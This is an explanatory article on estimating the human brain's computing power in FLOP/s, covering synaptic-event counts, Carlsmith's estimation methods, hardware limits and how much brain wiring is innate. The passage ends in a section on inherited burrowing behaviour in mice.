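# Brain wiring, learning and the comparison of synaptic events with computer FLOPS

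## What is being compared when a brain is measured in FLOPS?

FLOPS, short for floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a computer does arithmetic. Since at least the late 1980s, writers on artificial intelligence have used it, or similar measures such as instructions per second, to express the computing power of the human brain. They usually estimate how many nerve impulses arrive each second at all the brain's synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell acts on another. They then count each arrival as one or a few arithmetic operations, which gives a figure in the same unit as a chip's speed.

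A common objection to measuring a brain in FLOPS is that the number of signals passing between its cells is a poor guide to what it can do. On this view, a brain's abilities come mostly from how its cells are connected, a pattern that evolution, development and experience have all shaped. To judge this objection, we need to know roughly what a nerve cell does, what a FLOP is, and why anyone thought the two were alike.

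### Neurons and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) divides a typical neuron into branching dendrites that receive signals, a long fibre called the axon that carries impulses away, and a cell body between them. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it, which incoming signals raise or lower. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, runs down the axon to its terminals, which meet other cells at synapses.

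When a spike reaches the terminal, it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into the narrow gap between the cells. These bind to receptors on the receiving cell and raise or lower its voltage. Release is partly random, and some spikes have no effect. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives a human average of roughly 6,000 synapses per neuron; across the nervous system, about 80% of synapses excite the receiving cell and 20% inhibit it. A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse.

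Synapses differ in strength. The synaptic weight is the expected size of the voltage change that a spike causes in the receiving cell. It changes with the past activity of the two cells, among other things, and neuroscientists call such changes synaptic plasticity. Synapses also grow and disappear. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) uses "wiring" to mean both which neurons connect and how strongly. This is sensible because a change in strength can alter a circuit as much as a new connection can.

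Most operation counts begin with spikes at synapses, but neurons also signal through direct electrical junctions and through chemicals that drift past many cells at once. Non-neuronal cells called glia may also take part in signaling.

### Artificial neurons and FLOPs

An artificial neuron keeps very little of the biology. It takes some numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

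y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The output y, the neuron's activation, originally represented a firing rate, the number of spikes a cell emits per second, although modern networks also allow negative activations, which cannot be firing rates. An artificial neural network consists of many such units feeding one another. Most of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that define it, are weights. Zador notes that if N neurons all connect to one another, the network has about N² weights but only N thresholds. *Hostages* (2026) estimates that the largest current networks have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, while a human brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Those counts compare the amount of wiring, whereas a comparison in FLOPS is about activity.

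A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a string of significant digits multiplied by a base raised to some power. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. The EU's AI Act has a wider definition, which includes "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Readers often confuse FLOPs, which measure an amount of work, with FLOPS, also written FLOP/s, which measures a rate of work. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a thousand seconds does 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

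When a spike arrives at a synapse of weight w, the receiving cell's voltage goes, to a first approximation, from V to V + w, which is one addition and so one FLOP. A spike either arrives or does not, so the multiplication in the formula above is only ever by 1 or 0, and Carlsmith sees no need to count it. If the input x stands for a firing rate instead, each connection requires one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-accumulate), which is two FLOPs. But a rate is an average over several spikes, so the number of FLOPs per spike should be below two. Either way, a synaptic event corresponds to about one elementary step of arithmetic.

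Olin-Ammentorp likens synaptic events to floating-point operations to compare the energy efficiency of brains and chips, but calls the likeness "undoubtedly reductive" because real transmission unfolds over time and is partly random. Carlsmith argues that the likeness need not be literal. Even if the brain does nothing that resembles floating-point arithmetic, a machine doing enough of that arithmetic might still be able to perform the same tasks.

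A simple example illustrates the critics' concern. Take a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, that fires when the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. With weights of 1 and 1, it fires only if both inputs are on. With weights of 2 and 2, it fires if either is on, and with 2 and −2, it fires only if the first is on and the second is off. These are three different logical functions, but each requires the same two multiply-and-adds. In an ordinary artificial network of any size, the layout fixes the number of operations, whatever the weights. In a brain, changing the weights also changes which neurons fire, and therefore how many synaptic events follow, so wiring and event rate are not strictly independent.

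### Why people made the comparison

The original motive for comparing brains with computers was forecasting. The roboticist Hans Moravec opens the chapter *Power and Presence* (1998) with the thesis that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec estimated the computing power required by working out how many instructions a robot vision program needs to do the retina's job, then scaling up by the size of the brain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied neurons by connections per neuron by calculations per connection, and predicted that a thousand dollars would buy one brain's worth of calculation around 2023.

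Hardware has now reached the raw speed, though not at that price. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists a single Nvidia accelerator of 2026 at about 5 × 10¹⁶ very low-precision operations per second, more than twice Kurzweil's figure for a brain. But Kurzweil's 2001 essay calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and adds that its organisation and content matter too. In the interview *The Singularity*, Kurzweil granted that without the right software one would have only "an extremely fast calculator". Kurzweil expected scanning and modelling real brains to supply that software.

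Others have rejected the practice of forecasting human-level AI from the brain's estimated computing power. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens by ridiculing an imaginary Moravec for being so confident in his forecast. In one comparison, Yudkowsky points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers run on 20 watts.

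People have since used brain estimates for other purposes. Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's figures to help estimate what it would take to train, rather than run, AI systems. Sharma converts the world's energy supply into "brain-equivalents" as a rough yardstick, and says explicitly that this is not a claim about minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, asks how many AI systems with mind-like traits the future supply of chips could run.

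### The objection in two steps

Stated with some care, the objection runs as follows.

1. What a brain can do depends mostly on its wiring.
2. Therefore operation counts are a poor basis for comparing brains with computers.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection as soon as Moravec published. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that many AI researchers thought their problems were limited by the amount of knowledge in their programs, not by processor speed, in which case faster machines might not bring progress. Moravec answered that human intuition "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which concedes part of Hanson's point.

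In the same exchange Anders Sandberg supported Moravec with a rough count of the brain's spikes, treating each spike as one computer instruction. Moravec dismissed the counting of "neural switching events" because what a given amount of switching achieves depends heavily on structure. He added that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

Moravec, a leading hardware forecaster, thus accepted something close to (1) and took it as a reason not to count spikes, but still measured brains in instructions per second. These positions are consistent because he was counting the operations that an efficient program needs to get the same result as a piece of brain, whatever the neurons do inside. However, scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per cubic centimetre, and Sandberg objected that the retina is highly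 optimised and rather stereotyped. The effect of structure therefore remains as an uncertainty about the scaling.

The step from (1) to (2) also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one existing bridge. Studying that bridge can show how many bricks would be enough, but not the fewest possible or how to design a new one. Similarly, Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for the brain's tasks given the right software, and allows that the software may be very hard to create. The wiring objection damages the stronger claim that a computer with a brain's operation rate is therefore equal to a brain, but it hardly affects Carlsmith's claim, because "the right software" already includes whatever the wiring contributes.

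Carlsmith doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has a single meaning. It might mean the speed needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, or to do them with a system that engineers or a training process could actually find, or it might be a looser analogy with how people rate computers. A critic and a defender of brain estimates can easily mean different things by the phrase.

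### Two contrasts

Arguments about brains and FLOPS tend to confuse two largely unrelated distinctions. One is between the brain's wiring and the rate of synaptic events, and the other is between innate and learned wiring.

Olin-Ammentorp describes synapses as stationary and able to remain stable for long periods, and spikes as mobile signals that last only milliseconds. Synapses are widely thought to store memories, and spikes to carry passing information about the surroundings and the current state of mind. In a computer, the nearest counterpart to this difference between wiring and event rate is the difference between the contents of memory and the speed of the processor. The largest memory in Olin-Ammentorp's survey of 170 AI accelerators is 288 gigabytes, and the synapses of a human brain store an estimated 200 to 2,000 times as much. One chip could therefore match some estimates of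 the brain's event rate but lack the memory to store its wiring. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) also cites findings that memory bandwidth and communication delays between processors are key bottlenecks in simulating neurons. FLOP/s measures only one dimension of computing power, and it is often not the one that limits brain simulation.

Innate against learned wiring is a question about where the wiring came from. Innate wiring forms under genetic rules without depending on experience of the outside world; learned wiring is wiring that experience has changed during the individual's life. Here Zador and Moravec lean in opposite directions. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome's wiring rules supply the scaffolding for whatever an animal learns. Moravec agreed about insects, but compared the human brain to a featureless block of marble from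 which learning chisels away neurons as skills form. (Sandberg corrected the detail: the brain seems to trim synapses, not whole neurons.)

The objection to operation counts applies whether the brain's wiring is mostly innate or mostly learned. Learning to read changes a person's synapses, and a count of synaptic events per second captures that change no better than it captures a spider's inborn ability to hunt. Evidence that much of the brain's wiring is innate is therefore not, by itself, evidence against measuring brains in FLOPS, and evidence of powerful learning does not answer the objection. The origin of the wiring does matter when estimating what it would take to produce such wiring again.

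### Two meanings of "learning"

That question is hard to discuss clearly because neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use the word "learning" differently, as Zador explains. In neuroscience and psychology, learning is a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience within the animal's own lifetime. Researchers in those fields would not say that an embryo learns how to wire its retina. In machine learning, the word refers to any process that extracts statistical regularities from data and encodes them in a network's parameters. An artificial network has no obvious lifetime, so this definition does not distinguish what is innate from what is acquired later.

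Under the machine-learning definition, evolution is arguably a learner too. It has extracted regularities from the lives of a vast number of animals and passed them on through genomes, with the number of offspring as its reward signal. Zador describes two nested loops of optimisation, an outer loop of evolution over generations and an inner loop of learning within one life. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), evolution sets the network's initial state so that it learns well, and how well it learns then affects which individuals evolution selects.

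Training an artificial network has to do the work of both loops, evolution and learning within a lifetime, which is why Zador remarks that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". This makes it easy to misread comparisons of how much data networks and people learn from. *Hostages* reports that the largest networks train on some 10¹³ words or word fragments, while a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. The network's figure covers nearly everything that shaped its weights, but the person's figure leaves out everything evolution had already put into the brain.

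## How are synaptic events converted into FLOP/s?

The usual conversion takes an adult brain as it stands, leaves aside the evolution and learning that produced it, and multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOPs per spike

Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it estimates how much arithmetic would reproduce the effects of the brain's mechanisms. He takes the human brain to have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

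The top of this range is ten thousand times the bottom. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten, and the FLOPs per synaptic event contribute a factor of a hundred. Neuroscientists can estimate synapse counts from tissue samples and firing rates from electrode recordings. No instrument can measure the FLOPs per event, so the largest source of spread is also the one that depends most on judgement.

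### How often spikes arrive

A neuron can fire more than a hundred times a second, but it usually fires far less often. Recordings from living brains suggest average rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate from Shoham and colleagues (2005) that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

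Carlsmith gives the most weight to energy limits. Every spike uses energy, and Lennie (2003) estimated that the cortex has enough for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

The same reasoning may lower the event rate further. To reach 10¹⁵ events per second, a brain needs both the highest synapse count and the highest firing rate, and a spike uses more energy when it drives more synapses. Carlsmith says in a note that 10,000 synapses per neuron may be incompatible with the higher rates. Anyone who rules out that combination could reasonably narrow the range to 10¹³–10¹⁴ events per second, which also lowers the top of the FLOP/s range by a factor of ten.

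Most older estimates, including those by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Kurzweil, multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. These three differ mainly in the numbers they assume.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Published total | Events per second at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second | 10¹⁵ |
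| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10¹⁷ operations per second, at 5 bits per signal | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 10¹⁴ |

Lennie's energy figures rule out an average of 100 or 200 spikes a second. If all three estimates use a rate of one per second, their counts fall by factors of 10 to 200 and end up within Carlsmith's range. The estimates also differ in their units. Freitas (1996) counted 10¹⁴ bits per second and divided by the 64 bits a supercomputer uses for each number, which gave about 10¹² FLOP/s for the brain. Estimates of this kind range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith warns against treating them as independent evidence, since they are all wrong if counting spikes at synapses is the wrong approach.

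### What one synaptic event computes

At its simplest, a synaptic event adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, so the low end of the range counts it as one FLOP. The weight represents how much transmitter the synapse tends to release and how strongly the receptors respond, and it is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. An ordinary 32-bit FLOP is more precise than this addition needs to be. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimate that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Koch (1999) puts the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

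A fixed weight leaves out the randomness of release. At some synapses a spike has less than a 10% chance of releasing a packet of transmitter, and at others more than a 90% chance. A simulation could imitate this by drawing a random number for each event, which takes little computation if a simple probability distribution is enough. Most neural network models omit the randomness. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways.

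Treating each event as a single addition also ignores timing. The channels that transmitter opens take time to close, so each event changes the voltage over some milliseconds. Whether several spikes together make the cell fire can therefore depend on how closely they coincide. Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOPs per event for this. The upper figure of 100 covers those 40 FLOPs and leaves room for whatever else the simple model misses. Carlsmith acknowledges that he started from one FLOP and added a margin, so 100 is not a measured upper limit.

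A more consequential assumption is that a synapse requires no computation when no spike is arriving. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOPs per update. Counting events instead of time steps therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, which seems justified if nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes.

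### Firing, dendrites and learning

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. In Carlsmith's estimate, this takes about as much computation as the synapses do, even though each neuron has thousands of synapses. He counts arithmetic for a synapse only when a spike arrives, once a second or less, while a simulated neuron's voltage may need checking a thousand times a second.

The computation needed for a firing decision depends on the model of the neuron. Recalculating an artificial neuron's simple function every 10 milliseconds for 10¹¹ neurons takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Izhikevich's spiking model, which has only two equations, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of how ion channels produce a spike, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a whole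 brain. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is more detailed than necessary and uses it as a high estimate. His estimates for firing decisions therefore fall in the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, that he reached by counting synaptic events.

All three models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. But real dendrites can produce their own spikes, which Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded 5 to 10 times as often as spikes in the cell body. Inputs close together on one branch can also have a combined effect that differs from their sum.

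A toy example from Carlsmith suggests that this need not require many FLOPs. In the example, a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and a nonlinear function takes 10.

- A point neuron adds all 1,000 inputs and applies the function once, for 1,010 FLOPs.
- A branched neuron collects 100 inputs on each of ten branches, applies the function on every branch, then adds the ten results and applies it again. This takes 1,120 FLOPs.

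The branched neuron uses 11% more arithmetic than the point neuron and can compute things that the point neuron cannot. Because a dendrite is a tree, it cannot have more such branches than inputs, so with these operation counts the arithmetic can rise at most about elevenfold.

However, the example counts computation for every input at every step. At one spike per second, 1,000 inputs produce only about one event per millisecond. If the model must still recalculate a hundred branches every millisecond, the branches will account for most of the computation, and the total could rise a hundredfold or more. The elevenfold limit therefore may not hold for estimates that count only synaptic events.

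The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. This took a network of seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that such a network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. When they removed NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a far smaller network with one hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty seems to come from what those receptors do.

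Still, the network had to predict the voltage and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require, and the researchers thought a smaller network might succeed. Carlsmith adds that needing X to predict Y does not mean that Y can do whatever X can. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. The result shows that imitating one neuron's behaviour can take a lot of computation, but not how much of that behaviour contributes to thinking.

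Learning requires additional FLOPs because the model must also compute changes in the weights. Under Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two cells it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Gradient descent, which trains most artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network with fixed weights. Benna and Fusi (2016) describe each synapse by several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not wipe out old ones. Their model might need 2 to 30 times as many FLOPs as one with a single number per synapse.

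Slow changes should require few FLOP/s even if they are complicated. Zuo and colleagues (2005) found that in two weeks, adult mice lost and grew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. Carlsmith guesses that learning as a whole needs no more than 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, but counts it among his largest uncertainties. Konrad Kording, one of his experts, suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels. If it does, an estimate based on synaptic events would be too low, because ion channels far outnumber synapses.

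Carlsmith thinks glia, electrical junctions and chemicals that spread between cells probably do not change the total much. Most of these signals are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes at synapses.

Counting low-level events can also overestimate FLOP/s. Suppose someone applied the mechanistic method to a V100, an older Nvidia graphics chip, without knowing how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times per second. If they assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick, they would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴, 200,000 times fewer. The estimate is too high because the transistors are connected so that many work together on each operation. A single 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors, and a 32-bit one more than 20,000.

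Something similar may be true of the brain. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that about ten variables capture most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. If so, a model could represent groups of neurons instead of individual ones, and 10¹³ FLOP/s might be more than enough. On balance, Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more persuasive than those for higher ones. The chip example also gives the wiring objection limited support, because it shows that the number of events in a device can be a very poor measure of the useful arithmetic it does.

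### Estimates that start from tasks

The functional method avoids this problem by starting from what a piece of brain does. In the best-known example, Moravec estimated the computation done by the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he assumed ten detections of an edge or a movement per fibre per second, with 100 calculations per detection, which gives 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

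Besides detecting edges and movement, retinas adapt to light levels, anticipate where a moving object will be and signal when an expected flash fails to appear. Newer neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a single retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But reproducing the cells' actual spikes is a harder task, and nobody has shown that it requires such large networks. Carlsmith treats these estimates as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

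One version compares the visual cortex with software that labels photographs. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that was roughly as accurate as people on a standard test, takes about 10⁹ FLOPs per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so the comparable rate is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses how much more computing a fully human-like classifier would need and how much of the brain does this kind of work. In his middle case, the classifier needs 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and does the work of 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by that share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

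The share of the brain is the weakest step here. The visual cortex also responds to an animal's own movements and to where the animal thinks it is, and it learns as it works. Carlsmith illustrates how odd the question may be by asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no true answer, so even a figure as low as a millionth may not be an underestimate. The results fall near the mechanistic range, which is mildly reassuring, but the inputs are so loose that the results could hardly have ruled that range out.

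### Limits from energy and communication

Another approach looks for a ceiling in physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If reproducing the brain's work takes no more than one FLOP per erased bit, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. An 8-bit addition turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases at least 8 bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 10²¹ for a computer that performs such operations on the same power. With the multiplying circuits in today's digital chips, which erase about 500 bits per operation, it falls to 10¹⁹.

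The condition about one FLOP per bit matters because a calculation need not erase any information. A machine that multiplies two numbers and keeps the product and one of the numbers can recover the other, so it has lost nothing. Carlsmith compares this to estimating bricks from mortar. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and an old brick bridge contains 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but the mortar sets no such limit if the old bridge is made of steel.

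He is persuaded by how much energy the brain spends on each signal. A single cortical spike releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times k × T, while erasing one bit requires at least 0.69 times k × T. Hardware this inefficient is unlikely to also perform vast amounts of computation using almost no energy. A ceiling of about 10²¹ FLOP/s lies far above the mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, though the highest estimates from neural network models approach or exceed it. The advantage of this ceiling is that it holds for almost any wiring, since rearranging the connections does not change the energy supply.

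The communication method is based on how fast information moves. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured this in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. Computer scientists devised the unit to rate supercomputers by how quickly they search a large random network of points and links. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points, synapses as the links and each spike at a synapse as one crossing of a link. Using its own figures for synapses and firing rates, it estimated that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, its capacity is equivalent to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

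AI Impacts' TEPS-based estimate is less independent of the mechanistic method than it looks, because the brain's TEPS figure is a count of synaptic events. The estimate replaces the disputed 1 to 100 FLOPs per event with a factor of several hundred, taken from the designs of a few computers. There is no particular reason to expect that evolution produced the same balance between moving information and processing it.

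Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, got a much lower figure by comparing how fast brains and chips move data. He estimated that the brain moves about 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances and 10¹¹ over short ones. A V100 chip moves 3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second to other chips and 10¹² to and from its own memory. The argument is that if the chip is at least as good as the brain at communication, it is probably at least as good at arithmetic, so 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would match a brain. But the V100 stores far less than a brain and uses more than ten times the power, and including those comparisons would raise the estimate. Carlsmith gives neither communication estimate much weight.

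### Enough for the brain's tasks, or equivalent to the brain?

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary below 10%. Carlsmith, a philosopher, made these judgements after consulting more than 30 experts, and he notes that those who agreed to talk may lean towards low figures. He relies mainly on the mechanistic method and uses the other methods as rough checks.

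The word "enough" is important in that conclusion. If the old bridge whose bricks the builder counts is made of steel, the builder can still work out how many bricks would do the job of each beam, and the total will certainly be large enough. But it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to without saying in what respect. Brains are like the steel bridge, because nobody has shown that they run on FLOPs.

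Each of the four meanings that Carlsmith finds in "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has a difficulty of its own.

The minimum FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method is closest to his own question, but it is unknown because it depends on how efficient an algorithm can be. Christiano suspects that the brain is already close to the best possible for some tasks, in which case the minimum would not be far below the brain-based figures.

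Estimating the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks in a brain-like way requires deciding how closely a computer must imitate the brain. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with the video game Donkey Kong on a 1970s microprocessor, the MOS 6502. To play the game "the way the MOS 6502 does it", a modern computer might have to simulate every transistor, or only the logic gates, or only the larger units that add and compare numbers. Each choice describes the chip correctly but gives a different number of FLOP/s. Brain models can likewise work at the level of ion channels, neurons or whole populations of cells.

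**The FLOP/s needed by a system that people could find** is the amount that the first human-built systems with the brain's abilities will need. This is more useful for forecasting than the amount needed by an ideal program, which may exist without anyone ever writing it. Carlsmith prefers this version among those concerned with findability, but it requires predictions about research and training that cannot be made from neuroscience alone.

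One could draw a looser analogy with a computer and count the operations the brain performs per second, but "operation" has no fixed meaning. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so counting synaptic events instead needs to be justified.

One analogy measures a system by the FLOP/s needed to match it on every task the best possible programmer could make it do. For a V100, the answer would be about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, its actual speed, whatever software it is running. This measure would separate a brain's capacity from its present wiring, which is roughly what defenders of FLOP/s comparisons want. But a brain stores its program largely in its connections. If programming means only teaching by speech and text, the measure depends on how the brain already learns. If it includes altering synapses directly, someone must specify how much alteration would turn the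 brain into a different device. Carlsmith thinks there may be a reasonable limit but does not say where it lies.

### Rated speed and usable speed

All of these figures assume an idealised computer. Carlsmith supposes that it has enough memory, bandwidth and other resources to keep its arithmetic units busy, but not enough to look up every answer in a giant table. He does this to isolate the arithmetic requirement, since a program that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs them however good the rest of the machine is. His estimates alone therefore cannot show which real computers could match a brain.

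In practice, simulations often run out of memory before they run out of processing speed. When Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, the computer could not store all the synaptic weights, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the simulation regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step. A V100 holds about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so at one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill more than 3,000 of them. Those chips have a combined speed of over 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With one spike per synapse per second and one FLOP per spike, a simulation would use about a three-thousandth of that.

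Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from memory, also limits how fast it can simulate a brain. A V100 can do about 10¹⁴ FLOPs in a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes, so to reach full speed it has to do about 100 FLOPs for each byte it fetches. It can do this when multiplying large matrices, as when an artificial network processes many inputs together using the same weights. A simulation of a single brain reuses weights much less. Each arriving spike requires the weight of its synapse, which the chip fetches, adds to a voltage and may not need again for a second or more. If every event requires fetching a new byte, the chip can handle at most about 10¹² events per second. At one FLOP per event, that is about 1% of its rated speed.

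Brains are also sparse. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, and most neurons are silent at any given moment. Graphics chips work fastest on full grids of numbers, and they carry out multiplications by zero like any others. The chip maker Cerebras, which Carlsmith cites, estimates that ordinary hardware wastes 50% to 98% of its deep learning multiplications on zeros.

For a brain-like network, the waste could be greater. Suppose only one in ten places in the grid holds a synapse, and the chip works through the whole grid 100 times a second to keep track of when spikes arrive. A grid with 10¹⁴ synapses then has 10¹⁵ places, and the chip performs 10¹⁷ multiplications per second. If each neuron spikes once per second on average, only 10¹⁴ synaptic events occur per second, so 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted.

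Carlsmith regards such waste as an engineering challenge, not a fact about the brain, and some newer chips skip the zeros. A different algorithm might also do the brain's tasks without copying its connections one by one, using dense arithmetic that suits a graphics chip. But anyone who assumes that a chip rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could run a copy of the brain's network because the brain has 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second may underestimate the hardware needed by a factor of a hundred to several thousand.

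## How much of a brain's wiring is innate?

Operation counts take the adult brain's wiring as given. Zador thinks genes supply far more of that wiring than machine-learning researchers tend to assume. Many of these researchers picture a brain that starts nearly blank and gets its abilities from a powerful learning algorithm.

### Animals that function soon after birth

Zador begins with how little time young animals have to learn. One artificial network learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10⁷ labelled examples. To get that many in a year, a child would have to ask a question and get an answer every three seconds, day and night. Children don't learn to recognise things this way. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, have suggested that children learn mainly from unlabelled experience, which is far more plentiful.

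That may be part of the answer, but humans have an unusually long childhood. Squirrels leap from tree to tree when they are months old, a colt starts walking within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. Many animals function well after 10⁶ seconds of life (about twelve days) or 10⁵ (just over one day). Even an excellent learning algorithm would have little data in that time.

Some responses seem to need no learning. Mice react defensively to a shape looming overhead, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. These reactions are simple, though, so they don't show that complicated behaviour can also be innate.

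Burrowing is stronger evidence that some wiring is innate. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (2022) describes the burrow of the oldfield mouse, which has a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises towards the surface without breaking through. A close relative, the deer mouse, digs a small, simple burrow or none at all. Zador cites experiments in which young mice raised by mothers of another species grew up to build burrows like those of their biological parents. According to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* (2015), mice still dig their own species' burrow after several generations in the laboratory. The complex burrow probably evolved through changes at only a few places in the genome, which separately affect the length of the entrance tunnel and the presence of an escape tunnel.

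The fostering experiments show only that the difference between the species is inherited. A mouse may well improve its digging technique with practice, and the experiments do not identify which connections in the brain differ. It is reasonable to infer innate wiring from innate behaviour, because whatever guides the digging has to be stored somewhere and the brain's connections are the obvious place. But this does not tell us how many connections are involved.

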